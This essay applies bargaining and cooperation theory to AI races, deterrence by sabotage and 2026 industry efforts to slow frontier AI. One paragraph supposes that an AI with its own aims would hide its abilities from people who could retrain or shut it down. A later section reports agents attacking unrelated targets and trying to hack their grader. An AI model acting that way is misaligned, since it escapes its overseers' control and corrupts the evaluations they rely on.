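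The historians are probably right about Hobbes, but that doesn't show whether states need a common power, because Waltz's argument doesn't depend on Hobbes. Bull understood well how states differ from persons, but he still thought that the logic of rivalry underlay the whole system and became visible in a crisis.

### How cooperation can last without a sovereign

Two neighbours who meet repeatedly can keep the peace if each threatens to stop cooperating after a breach. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested milder forms of this threat in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited specialists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperated at the first meeting and then copied the other program's previous move. It won again in a second, larger tournament, whose entrants knew the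 results of the first. Its success depended partly on the other programs entered, so it is not the best policy everywhere.

Axelrod found similar behaviour on the Western Front in the First World War. Units that faced each other for weeks often avoided seriously harming each other. They shelled the same places at the same hours, and snipers repeatedly hit one spot on a wall to show what they could do if provoked. This restraint broke down when commanders ordered raids on enemy trenches, because raiding parties had to bring back prisoners or leave bodies, so they could not just pretend to fight.

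This kind of reciprocity is fragile if the parties misread each other. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, two neighbours who both play tit for tat get 3 each time they meet. If one of them once mistakes a peaceful act for an attack, he retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and they alternate attacks until one chooses not to retaliate. During that time, each alternates between getting 4 and 0, an average of 2.

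Institutions can reduce such mistakes. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that self-interested states would want international institutions even though no one can compel the strongest states. A standing organisation with agreed rules lowers the transaction costs of finding partners and of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing deals. It gives states a shared standard for judging conduct, and it connects many agreements, so a government that cheats on one risks its reputation in others. Keohane's main cases were trade, money and oil among rich market economies, most of them allies. Joseph Grieco, a realist critic, replied in 1988 that rivals also care who gains more. A deal that makes both richer may look bad to the state that gains less if the other can spend the difference on weapons.

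Comparing international law with constitutional law also gives reason to doubt that states need a common power. *Law for Leviathan* (2024), by the legal scholar Daryl Levinson, identifies two difficulties in making law for states. Nobody has the final say on what the law requires, and nobody can force states to obey it. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of the book, explains that constitutional law has the same difficulties, since the government it restrains also commands the police and the army. Yet many governments leave office when they lose an election, so force from above cannot be the only thing that restrains powerful institutions.

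It is harder to show that the law itself restrains states. The review quotes George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because those treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. Dyzenhaus (2014), in *Hobbes on the International Rule of Law*, grants that compliance with international law is difficult to trace to legal constraint, but says the same of a state's compliance with its own domestic law. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence would be a state that kept following a rule after doing so had come to harm its interests.

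### The fishers of Alanya

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, some for centuries. One case in her *Governing the Commons* (1990), drawn from Fikret Berkes's fieldwork, is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred men fished from small boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. Members of the local cooperative spent more than ten years trying out rules.

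Under the system they arrived at, the fishers listed each September everyone licensed to fish there and a set of named fishing spots, far enough apart that a net at one did not block the fish heading for the next. They drew lots for starting places. Each boat moved one spot east every day from September to January, and one spot west every day from January to May, which matched the migration of the fish and gave everybody a turn at the good places.

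The rules made cheating easy to notice. A man who went to a good spot on the wrong day would find its rightful user there, who had good reason to defend it. Other fishers would support the rightful user because they wanted their own turns respected. The fishers settled most of their few disputes in the coffeehouse. No official had to patrol the water, although the fishers left copies of the lists with the mayor and the local gendarmes.

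Hobbes would have wanted a common power to make the losers respect a draw for fishing spots. At Alanya, fishers who drew poor spots accepted the result largely because they would have a better one within days. Ostrom still classed the arrangement as fragile, partly because the fishers had no firm limit on who could join.

Ostrom drew eight design principles from her longer-lasting cases. The resource has clear boundaries and a clear set of users. The rules suit local conditions, and most people affected by the rules can help change them. The monitors are users or answer to users, and penalties start small and rise with repeated offences. Users can settle disputes in a cheap, nearby forum, and outside governments let them organise. In large systems, small groups operate inside bigger ones. These principles describe institutions that survived, and Ostrom did not present them as a guarantee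 of success.

### Which conditions hold among rival great powers

Great powers meet some of these conditions better than a village does. They are few, they know who the others are, they expect to deal with each other for decades, and each can refuse any rule it had no part in making.

How well states can monitor an agreement depends on what it restricts. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and some nuclear missiles, and each promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. They also set up a joint commission to discuss suspected breaches. The arrangement worked tolerably well, even between enemies, because missile silos are large and fixed in place. It would work much less well for something a state can hide in an ordinary building.

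Gradually increasing penalties suit disputes over tariffs or fishing rights, where the injured party loses a little and can respond in kind, but they don't work against a breach that disarms the victim. The fishers could also have gone to the gendarmes if they had failed to settle a dispute in the coffeehouse, whereas great powers have no higher authority to turn to. Cooperation among great powers therefore seems most likely to last where a breach is visible, a single breach is survivable, and cheating yields an advantage only slowly. Agreements to control decisive weapons may meet none of these conditions.

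### Nuclear weapons and the Baruch Plan

Nuclear weapons undermined Bull's point that states are less vulnerable than persons, because a single blow could now destroy a state and its people. John Herz argued in 1957 that states had been the basic units of politics because they could protect what lay inside their frontiers, and that nuclear weapons had ended this protection as gunpowder had ended the protection of castles. Hans Morgenthau, perhaps the most influential realist of his generation, came to support a world state because of the nuclear danger, as Grewal notes. Grewal calls this position an imitation of Hobbes, since Hobbes never drew that conclusion, but it is a natural conclusion if states have become as vulnerable as persons.

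The United States made a limited proposal of this kind in June 1946, when it alone had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. It would do its own research so that its inspectors understood what they were inspecting. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

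The Soviet Union made a counter-proposal five days later. Andrei Gromyko, its representative, wanted a treaty that first banned the weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months. Controls would come afterwards, and the veto would remain. At the end of December, the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

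The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over who should act first, which is the problem Hobbes describes in covenants where both sides perform later. Whichever side went first would have to rely on the other's promise, whether that meant the Soviet Union opening its territory and giving up its programme or the United States destroying its bombs. Their positions were also unequal, because American scientists would still know how to build a bomb after the United States had destroyed its last one.

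The veto was a different obstacle. Soviet leaders expected the United States and its friends to dominate the authority, so they saw it as the other side's enforcer. Better inspection would not have answered that objection. Stalin also probably would not have accepted any plan that stopped him from getting the bomb, and some Americans had little wish to give up theirs, so the failure may not show that agreement was impossible between two willing governments.

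Fear of nuclear weapons did not lead states to unite. Bull, writing in 1981, observed that mutual deterrence had frozen the nuclear powers in the posture of gladiators, and that many people saw their vulnerability as a new guarantee of peace. The weapons had not made states equal either, because most states did not have them. The nuclear powers had become as easy to kill as individual people, but they were still dangerous to attack. Deterrence depended on the possibility that a country could retaliate from submarines at sea after losing its cities, whereas a man killed in his sleep, in Hobbes's state of nature, cannot hit back.

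### Objections to a world state, and a prediction

Even if states did need a common power, living under one might be worse than going without. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant agreed with Hobbes that states without a superior are in a condition of war, but he preferred many separate states to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose force as the territory they govern grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed a league of free republics that would renounce war among themselves while keeping their independence.

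Kant's argument about size was stronger in 1795, when an order might take months to cross an empire. Better communications weaken that argument but do not reduce the worry about despotism. People under a bad government can sometimes flee to another country or hope that a rival power will restrain their own, and a world state would remove both possibilities. Waltz also objected that the prospect of a world government would lead states to prepare for a civil war over who should control it.

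Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that anarchy among states will end itself, probably within two centuries. In his account, as weapons become more destructive, war becomes less tolerable and the group that can provide security grows larger. People and states also keep struggling until others recognise them as equals. Wendt expects the system to become a society of states with some rules, then a wider society that also protects individuals, then a system of collective security, in which each state treats an attack on any other as an attack on itself. The last stage is a common authority over organised violence. States might keep their own cultures and most of their own government.

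Wendt's mechanism is plausible as a tendency but much less convincing as a proof of inevitability. Deterrence can make war rarer and reduce the pressure to unite, as it seems to have done since 1945. States may also settle for recognition as independent equals, which they can have without merging. A catastrophic war could stop the process before it finished, though Wendt would reply that the survivors would start again.

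### What AI would have to change

The nuclear case suggests that advanced AI would make states as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals only if it made a surprise attack safe for the attacker, for example by reliably finding submarines or disabling the networks through which a government orders retaliation. Making attacks more destructive would not be enough, since great powers can already destroy each other. If a surprise attack were safe, two equally advanced states would have reason to fear each other more because they were equal, and Jaede's argument that equal states deter each other would fail.

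Who gained the ability would matter as much. If many states or small groups could do this to a great power, Hobbes's premise that the weakest can kill the strongest would be true of states for the first time. If only one state could do it, that state might conquer the others and establish the universal monarchy that Kant feared. Rivals might also attack a state that was about to gain such a lead. An AI system that enforced agreements over all states would raise Kant's objection in another form.

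Hobbes's case for tolerating rivalry between kings also depends on that rivalry leaving their subjects free to work. If AI let hostile states or gangs keep shutting down a country's power stations, ports and banks from abroad, its people would lose much of that freedom even if their state was in no danger of being conquered.

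## How fast shifts of power lead to war or racing

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two governments that foresee the damage have a reason to settle their dispute some other way. For Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the central puzzle about war is why they sometimes fight anyway. Waltz had argued that wars happen under anarchy, where no authority stands above states, because nothing prevents them. Fearon replies that states are also free to make a deal. If both would prefer some deal to a war, anarchy explains the war only if it somehow prevents them from reaching any such deal.

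### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose two states claim a territory worth 1 to each of them. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner would take the whole territory. Fighting would reduce the first state's payoff by *a* and the second's by *b*, whoever won. The first can therefore expect *p* − *a* from a war, and the second 1 − *p* − *b*. The second does better than that by letting the first have any share smaller than *p* + *b*, so both are better off than in a war if the first gets a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

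If the first state's chance of winning, p, is 0.6 and each side's cost of war is 0.1, the first state can expect 0.5 from fighting and the second 0.3. Both do better than by fighting if they agree on a deal that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7. A weaker second state would have to accept a worse deal, but it would still prefer that deal to war.

Fearon needs only a few assumptions for this result. The states must recognise that there is a true probability of victory, even if they disagree about it. Their leaders must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff (he names Hitler as a possible exception). The states must be able to divide the prize, or to make up for an uneven division with money or other concessions. He also treats each state as a single decision-maker. A ruler who keeps the gains of a war while soldiers and taxpayers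 bear the losses may not want a deal. Fearon thinks such rulers matter a great deal in practice, but he sets them aside to find out why even governments without this incentive go to war.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that deals exist even for prizes that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. The two states could draw lots for the holy site, giving the first state the same 0.6 chance it would have in a war. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and the other's from 0.3 to 0.4, because both would avoid the losses of fighting. But, as with Hobbes's lotteries, nothing makes the loser respect the draw. Powell therefore counts indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, in which a deal that is better for both sides fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and nothing prevents that. That leaves commitment problems and private information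 as the two main reasons why rational governments fight.

### What rivals hide from each other

Private information is what a party knows about its own strength, aims or valuations and has reason to hide or misstate. Suppose the first state has secretly improved its army and puts its chance of winning a war at 0.8, while the second still thinks that chance is 0.5. If fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1, the first will accept no less than 0.7 of what is in dispute and the second will concede no more than 0.6, so no deal satisfies both.

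The first state cannot solve this by announcing how strong it is, because a weak state would say the same. Proving its strength may be unwise. In Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own reformed army. Explaining its plans might have persuaded Russia to concede more, but it would also have helped Russia to defeat them. A state can make its warnings more believable by taking a step that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but that can itself lead to war.

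States may also be unable to prove that their aims are peaceful. This contributes to what John Herz called the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. A missile shield, for example, protects a country's cities from attack, but it also protects them from retaliation if that country attacks first. Its neighbours respond by building more missiles, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

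AI does badly on the second of Jervis's tests. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that its civilian and military uses are often identical in function. A rival looking at a data centre from outside may be unable to tell whether the centre is being used to design medicines or weapons. Fearon accepts that the security dilemma can produce arms races but denies that it explains war by itself, since frightened states can still bargain.

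More information does not always bring peace. Powell observes that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. By then, its leaders had concluded that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. A model in which war comes only from ignorance does not easily explain this case.

### Promises that a rising power would break

Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, say the next five years and the five after that. A war now settles who gets the prize in both periods and reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1. Neither side discounts the future. The rising side has a 0.3 chance of winning a war now and a higher chance in the second period. It also makes the offers when the two sides bargain.

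The declining side has a 0.7 chance of winning now, so it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.3, from an immediate war. If it waits, the rising side will offer it in the second period only what the declining side could then expect from a war.

| Payoff to the declining side | Rival rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | Rival rises from 0.3 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Most it can get in the first period | 1.0 | 1.0 |
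| What it gets in the second period | 0.4 | 0 |
| Most it can get by waiting | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If the rising side's chance of winning climbs to 0.5, it can avoid war by leaving the declining side 0.9 of the prize in the first period. The declining side gets another 0.4 in the second period, for a total of 1.3, which is as much as it would get from war. The rising side gets 0.7 over both periods, compared with 0.5 from fighting.

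If the chance climbs to 0.9, even the whole prize in the first period is too little to stop the declining side from attacking. Neither side is misinformed or enjoys fighting, and both can see that a split of 1.4 for the declining side and 0.6 for the rising side would beat the 1.3 and 0.5 they expect from war. But the declining side would have to collect 0.4 of its share in the second period, when its rival could refuse to hand over anything.

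In a preventive war, a declining state fights because it fears the terms it would later have to accept from a stronger rival. Fearon stresses that it need not expect the rival to attack. For example, German leaders in 1914 expected Russia to press harder in the Balkans as its army grew. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear would have caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

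Pre-emptive wars have a different cause, the advantage of striking first. Suppose the first state in the earlier example would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked and 0.45 if the other did. It would then attack unless it got at least 0.65 of the territory, but the other state would concede no more than 0.55. Fearon thinks advantages this large have rarely caused wars directly. Smaller advantages still make other causes of war more dangerous, because they narrow the range of safe deals.

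The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. In the two-period example, the declining side attacks if its rival's chance of winning will exceed 0.6. If the declining side made the offers, the limit would be 0.8, because it could keep the savings from peace for itself. Powell gives a more general condition: war occurs no matter which side makes the offers if the shift in one period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the rising side could guarantee itself 0.5 by fighting now, or 0.8 by fighting in the second period once its chance of winning is 0.9. That increase of 0.3 is larger than the 0.2 the two sides save, so they fight.

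The same rise can pass peacefully if it is slower. Suppose the prize lasts four periods and the rising side's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.9. The rising side can keep the peace by leaving the declining side the whole prize in the first two periods, 0.7 of it in the third and nothing in the last. At every point, the declining side gets as much by waiting as by fighting. If the chance had jumped from 0.3 to 0.9 after the first period, no offer would have been enough to keep the peace.

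States sometimes bargain over things that are themselves sources of power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Advanced AI chips could raise the same problem, since a state that let its rival buy them would be weaker in the next negotiation. Powell finds that such concessions need not end in war if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly, but that a single concession that shifts it a long way is dangerous.

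Peace can also fail because it is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell cites the letter to show that a state may attack a rival it could deter, if deterring it forever would cost more than one war. An AI race with no end in sight could give states the same reason to attack.

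### Superintelligence as a sudden shift

Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government that expected a rival to get it soon, and to become almost unbeatable, would be like the declining side whose rival is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.9. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes this argument in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (OscarD, 2025). He thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all the others. Nobody could then punish it for breaking its treaties, so rivals would have little reason to trust a promise of restraint. They would not object to the technology itself, and if its owner could guarantee to leave them alone and share the wealth, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

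He thinks hidden progress adds to the danger. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what runs inside it, and developers may keep their best systems for internal use. He is less sure that openness would help, since a government that discovered how far behind it was might become more alarmed. The two-period example supports this doubt, because the declining side attacks when it can foresee its loss of power.

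The same reasoning could apply to people and an AI system with aims of its own. If each could do the other serious damage, both would do better to divide what they wanted than to fight over it. But a system whose abilities were growing quickly could not easily convince people that it would respect the division later. Nor could people easily convince the system that they would leave it alone while they could still retrain it or switch it off. The system would also have a reason to hide its abilities from people. This argument assumes that the system's aims conflict with people's and that it is strong enough to make them bargain.

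### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that threatened states will attack a rival's AI projects before they attack its armies. A rival's superintelligence project endangers other states whether it succeeds or fails, the paper argues, because a rival that controlled the result could dominate them, and one that lost control of it could get everyone killed. Other states would therefore disable the project before it finished, and a government that foresaw this would have little reason to start. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear powers.

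The escalation they describe begins with spying on developers and moves to covert sabotage, such as a blackmailed employee corrupting the training data or hackers spoiling a training run. It then proceeds to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, strikes on data centres, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They consider defence impractical because nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

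In the two-period example, the threat of sabotage is believable because the declining side would gain by carrying it out. If sabotage keeps the rising side's chance at 0.3, the declining side can still get 0.6 in the second period instead of nothing. It therefore benefits as long as it gives up less than 0.6 to carry out the sabotage and does not provoke a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to maintain this standoff. They recommend that governments spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They also recommend that rivals be able to see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope that fear of sabotage will lead states to accept inspection.

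Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and use force against any rival racing to superintelligence. That forecast could be wrong at several points.

An AI project may become dangerous gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear launch, so a state might strike a harmless project by mistake or notice a dangerous one too late. Hendrycks and colleagues propose transparency as the answer, but rivals would have to agree to some of it first. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests tying any threat of force to published safety standards. A developer would then at least know which actions would bring an attack.

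A second difficulty is that secret sabotage doesn't send a clear signal. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so an attack can pass for an accident. But a developer who blames a software fault has received no warning and will probably try again. Deniability also makes sabotage more tempting because, as the political scientist Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, deniable attacks are hard to deter with threats of retaliation.

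States can also try to protect their AI facilities by hiding, hardening or duplicating them, as Mueller notes. A rival that no longer expected cyberattacks to work would have more reason to consider missile strikes, possibly against a nuclear-armed state. At best, sabotage probably only delays AI development, since researchers keep what they have already learned. Mutual assured AI malfunction therefore seems more convincing as an account of what frightened governments would be tempted to do than as a basis for stable peace.

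### Racing without fighting

Competition for a new technology can be dangerous even if nobody attacks anybody. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explain why with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

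A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own skill or the other's, both choose a care level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Slightly more care would make a team's victory safer but would lower its chance of winning by enough to cancel the benefit.

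Now suppose both teams know both skill levels, and one is 0.3 ahead. If the leader's care went above 0.3, the other team could win by taking less. The leader therefore sets its care at 0.3, and the risk is 70%. The average gap between two such teams is one third, so the average risk is about 67%. Knowing each other's progress has raised it from 50%, because the team that is behind now knows how much care it must give up to win.

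Less enmity would greatly reduce the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, a team that is 0.3 behind will let the leader win as long as the leader's care level is no higher than 0.6. At the same enmity, two teams that knew nothing about their skills would take full care, though two fully informed teams would still run an average risk of about 42%. More competitors increase the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it is 80% if no team knows any team's skill and about 83% if every team knows them all.

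These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not predict the risk from real AI projects. In the model, taking care always slows a team down, one winner takes everything, and the teams cannot make agreements. The last assumption matters most for the result about information, because rivals who had agreed to a joint limit could use the same information to check that the others were keeping to it.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage thinks that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, worries more about a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and she suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Both may be right, since he is mainly concerned with haste and she with governments misjudging one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result suggests that her proposal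 could encourage more haste if the openness comes without any agreement.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who expect the greatest risk just after AI provides a new military capability, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. States under pressure from rivals may deploy such systems before that period ends.

### Why AI might shift power less, or more slowly

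Fearon himself doubts that AI will upset the balance between nuclear powers. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with far better AI still could not safely invade a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop smuggled bombs. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

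In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons make war more costly. If war cost each side 0.4 in the two-period example, the declining side could expect only 1.0 from attacking. It would get the same without fighting if it took the whole prize in the first period and nothing in the second, so even a rise to 0.9 need not lead to war.

This argument is strong against the fear of conquest by a better-equipped nuclear rival, but it applies less to countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon also grants that early users of military AI might seize marginal territory, and that a state whose deterrent looked weaker would build more weapons. He takes no considered position on AI systems that independently act against people, although loss of control is half of Hendrycks and colleagues' case for sabotage.

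Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* takes a similar view of surprise attacks. Advanced AI might identify the attack with the best odds, but that attack would still be a gamble. According to the paper, AI might plausibly do much better than people only in cyberattacks, and past cyberattacks have been costly but have never disabled a whole society. That record is weaker evidence about AI systems that find software flaws much faster than people can.

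New ideas also take time to add to a state's power. A government with a good design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained operators and officers who agree on how to use it. Such delays would make a sudden jump in power more like the four-period example, in which the rising side can keep the peace. A lead of a few months would matter only if the leading state could turn it into a lasting advantage before others caught up. Mueller thinks China might even be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first and then copy its work. But he also notes that a state with a lead might attack to keep it.

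A rising state can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon compares this with the compensation European powers sometimes allowed one another when one of them gained territory. The leading AI state might give its rivals chips, models or a share of the profits. These gifts would reassure the rivals only if the leading state could not easily take them back, so chips it could switch off remotely would not help much.

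Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than what it can actually do. A government that wrongly expects its rival's chance of winning to reach 0.9 has the same reason to attack as one that is right. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* similarly criticizes companies and politicians who warn that the other side could gain an insurmountable lead. These warnings encourage both countries to race, and each can then point to the other's efforts as proof that the warnings were justified.

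## Attempts to slow AI development together

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted development to slow down, but none could make the others do so. Their behaviour helps to show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company would race even if it were sure its rivals would slow down, or an assurance game, where each would slow down if it were sure the others would too.

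### A pledge to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, explains that the policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

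Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by PC Gamer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

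The prisoner's dilemma predicts this withdrawal, since a player who has promised to cooperate unconditionally does better by taking the promise back. But a player in an assurance game would also take it back if he expected the others to race, which was the reason Anthropic gave. An observer could tell the two games apart only by seeing what the company did when its rivals slowed down.

In June Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, argues that the company will never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival will always refuse. Players in an assurance game would be expected to make conditional offers, but this one is weak evidence of such a game, since a company that meant to cheat could have made it just as easily.

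Anthropic sometimes held back without a pledge. According to Tech Trenches, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. This kind of restraint is easier for a company that is ahead.

### A letter and two pauses

In July more than 1,100 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and their signatures didn't commit any company to anything. Kaplan signed five months after defending the withdrawal of Anthropic's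 pledge. These positions are consistent if he wanted joint restraint but thought it was useless for one company to hold back alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in the usual way, as a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly because it helped to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge could be most of what the companies need if they are in an assurance game, but it would not remove the temptation to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma.

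The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

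Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry in mid-August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement to do this. They also had no equivalent of race stewards, who penalise drivers for overtaking under a yellow flag.

In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether rivals followed comparable standards. Neither game predicts that a company would stop alone without knowing what its rivals would do.

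### When it pays to slow down alone

A developer may still gain by pausing alone if it would bear enough of the harm from an accident itself. Suppose a delay would cost it $5 billion in lost business and lower the chance of a $1 trillion accident by ten percentage points. The delay would reduce expected damage by $100 billion, but the developer would gain only if it would bear more than 5% of the damage, through lawsuits, lost customers or stolen technology. If it would bear 2%, the delay would save it an expected $2 billion and cost it $5 billion, so it would go ahead without pausing.

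OpenAI had good reason to think it would bear a large share of the harm from another attack by its own agents. Anthropic later decided to delay training a new model, partly to stop anyone stealing its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. That decision also protected the company, and any company would guard property that valuable, even if it cared only about itself.

This kind of self-interest protects less against rare, enormous disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the same $5 billion delay lowered the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by half a percentage point, the delay would be worth $50 billion to the world but at most $2.5 billion to a company worth $500 billion. The company's executives might still delay if they feared for their own lives.

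### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

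He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depended on rivals and governments.

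Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

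The promise about evaluators is the best test of these replies, because it was specific and OpenAI matched it immediately. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let evaluators in but don't show them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. So the promise has led to some cooperation, though less than the companies announced.

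Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry's promises to regulate itself, doubts that evaluators can do much without the law. Amodei compared evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that evaluators cannot punish anyone. They could still help companies that were willing to slow down but didn't trust one another, provided the companies let them report what they found.

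### What the companies did next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Before the last of those releases, Anthropic told investors that it was delaying training of a new model. A company that continues at full speed while a rival holds back is behaving as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. But Google may have thought its models were safe, and releasing a finished model is different from training a more capable one. None of these releases broke a promise, since Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

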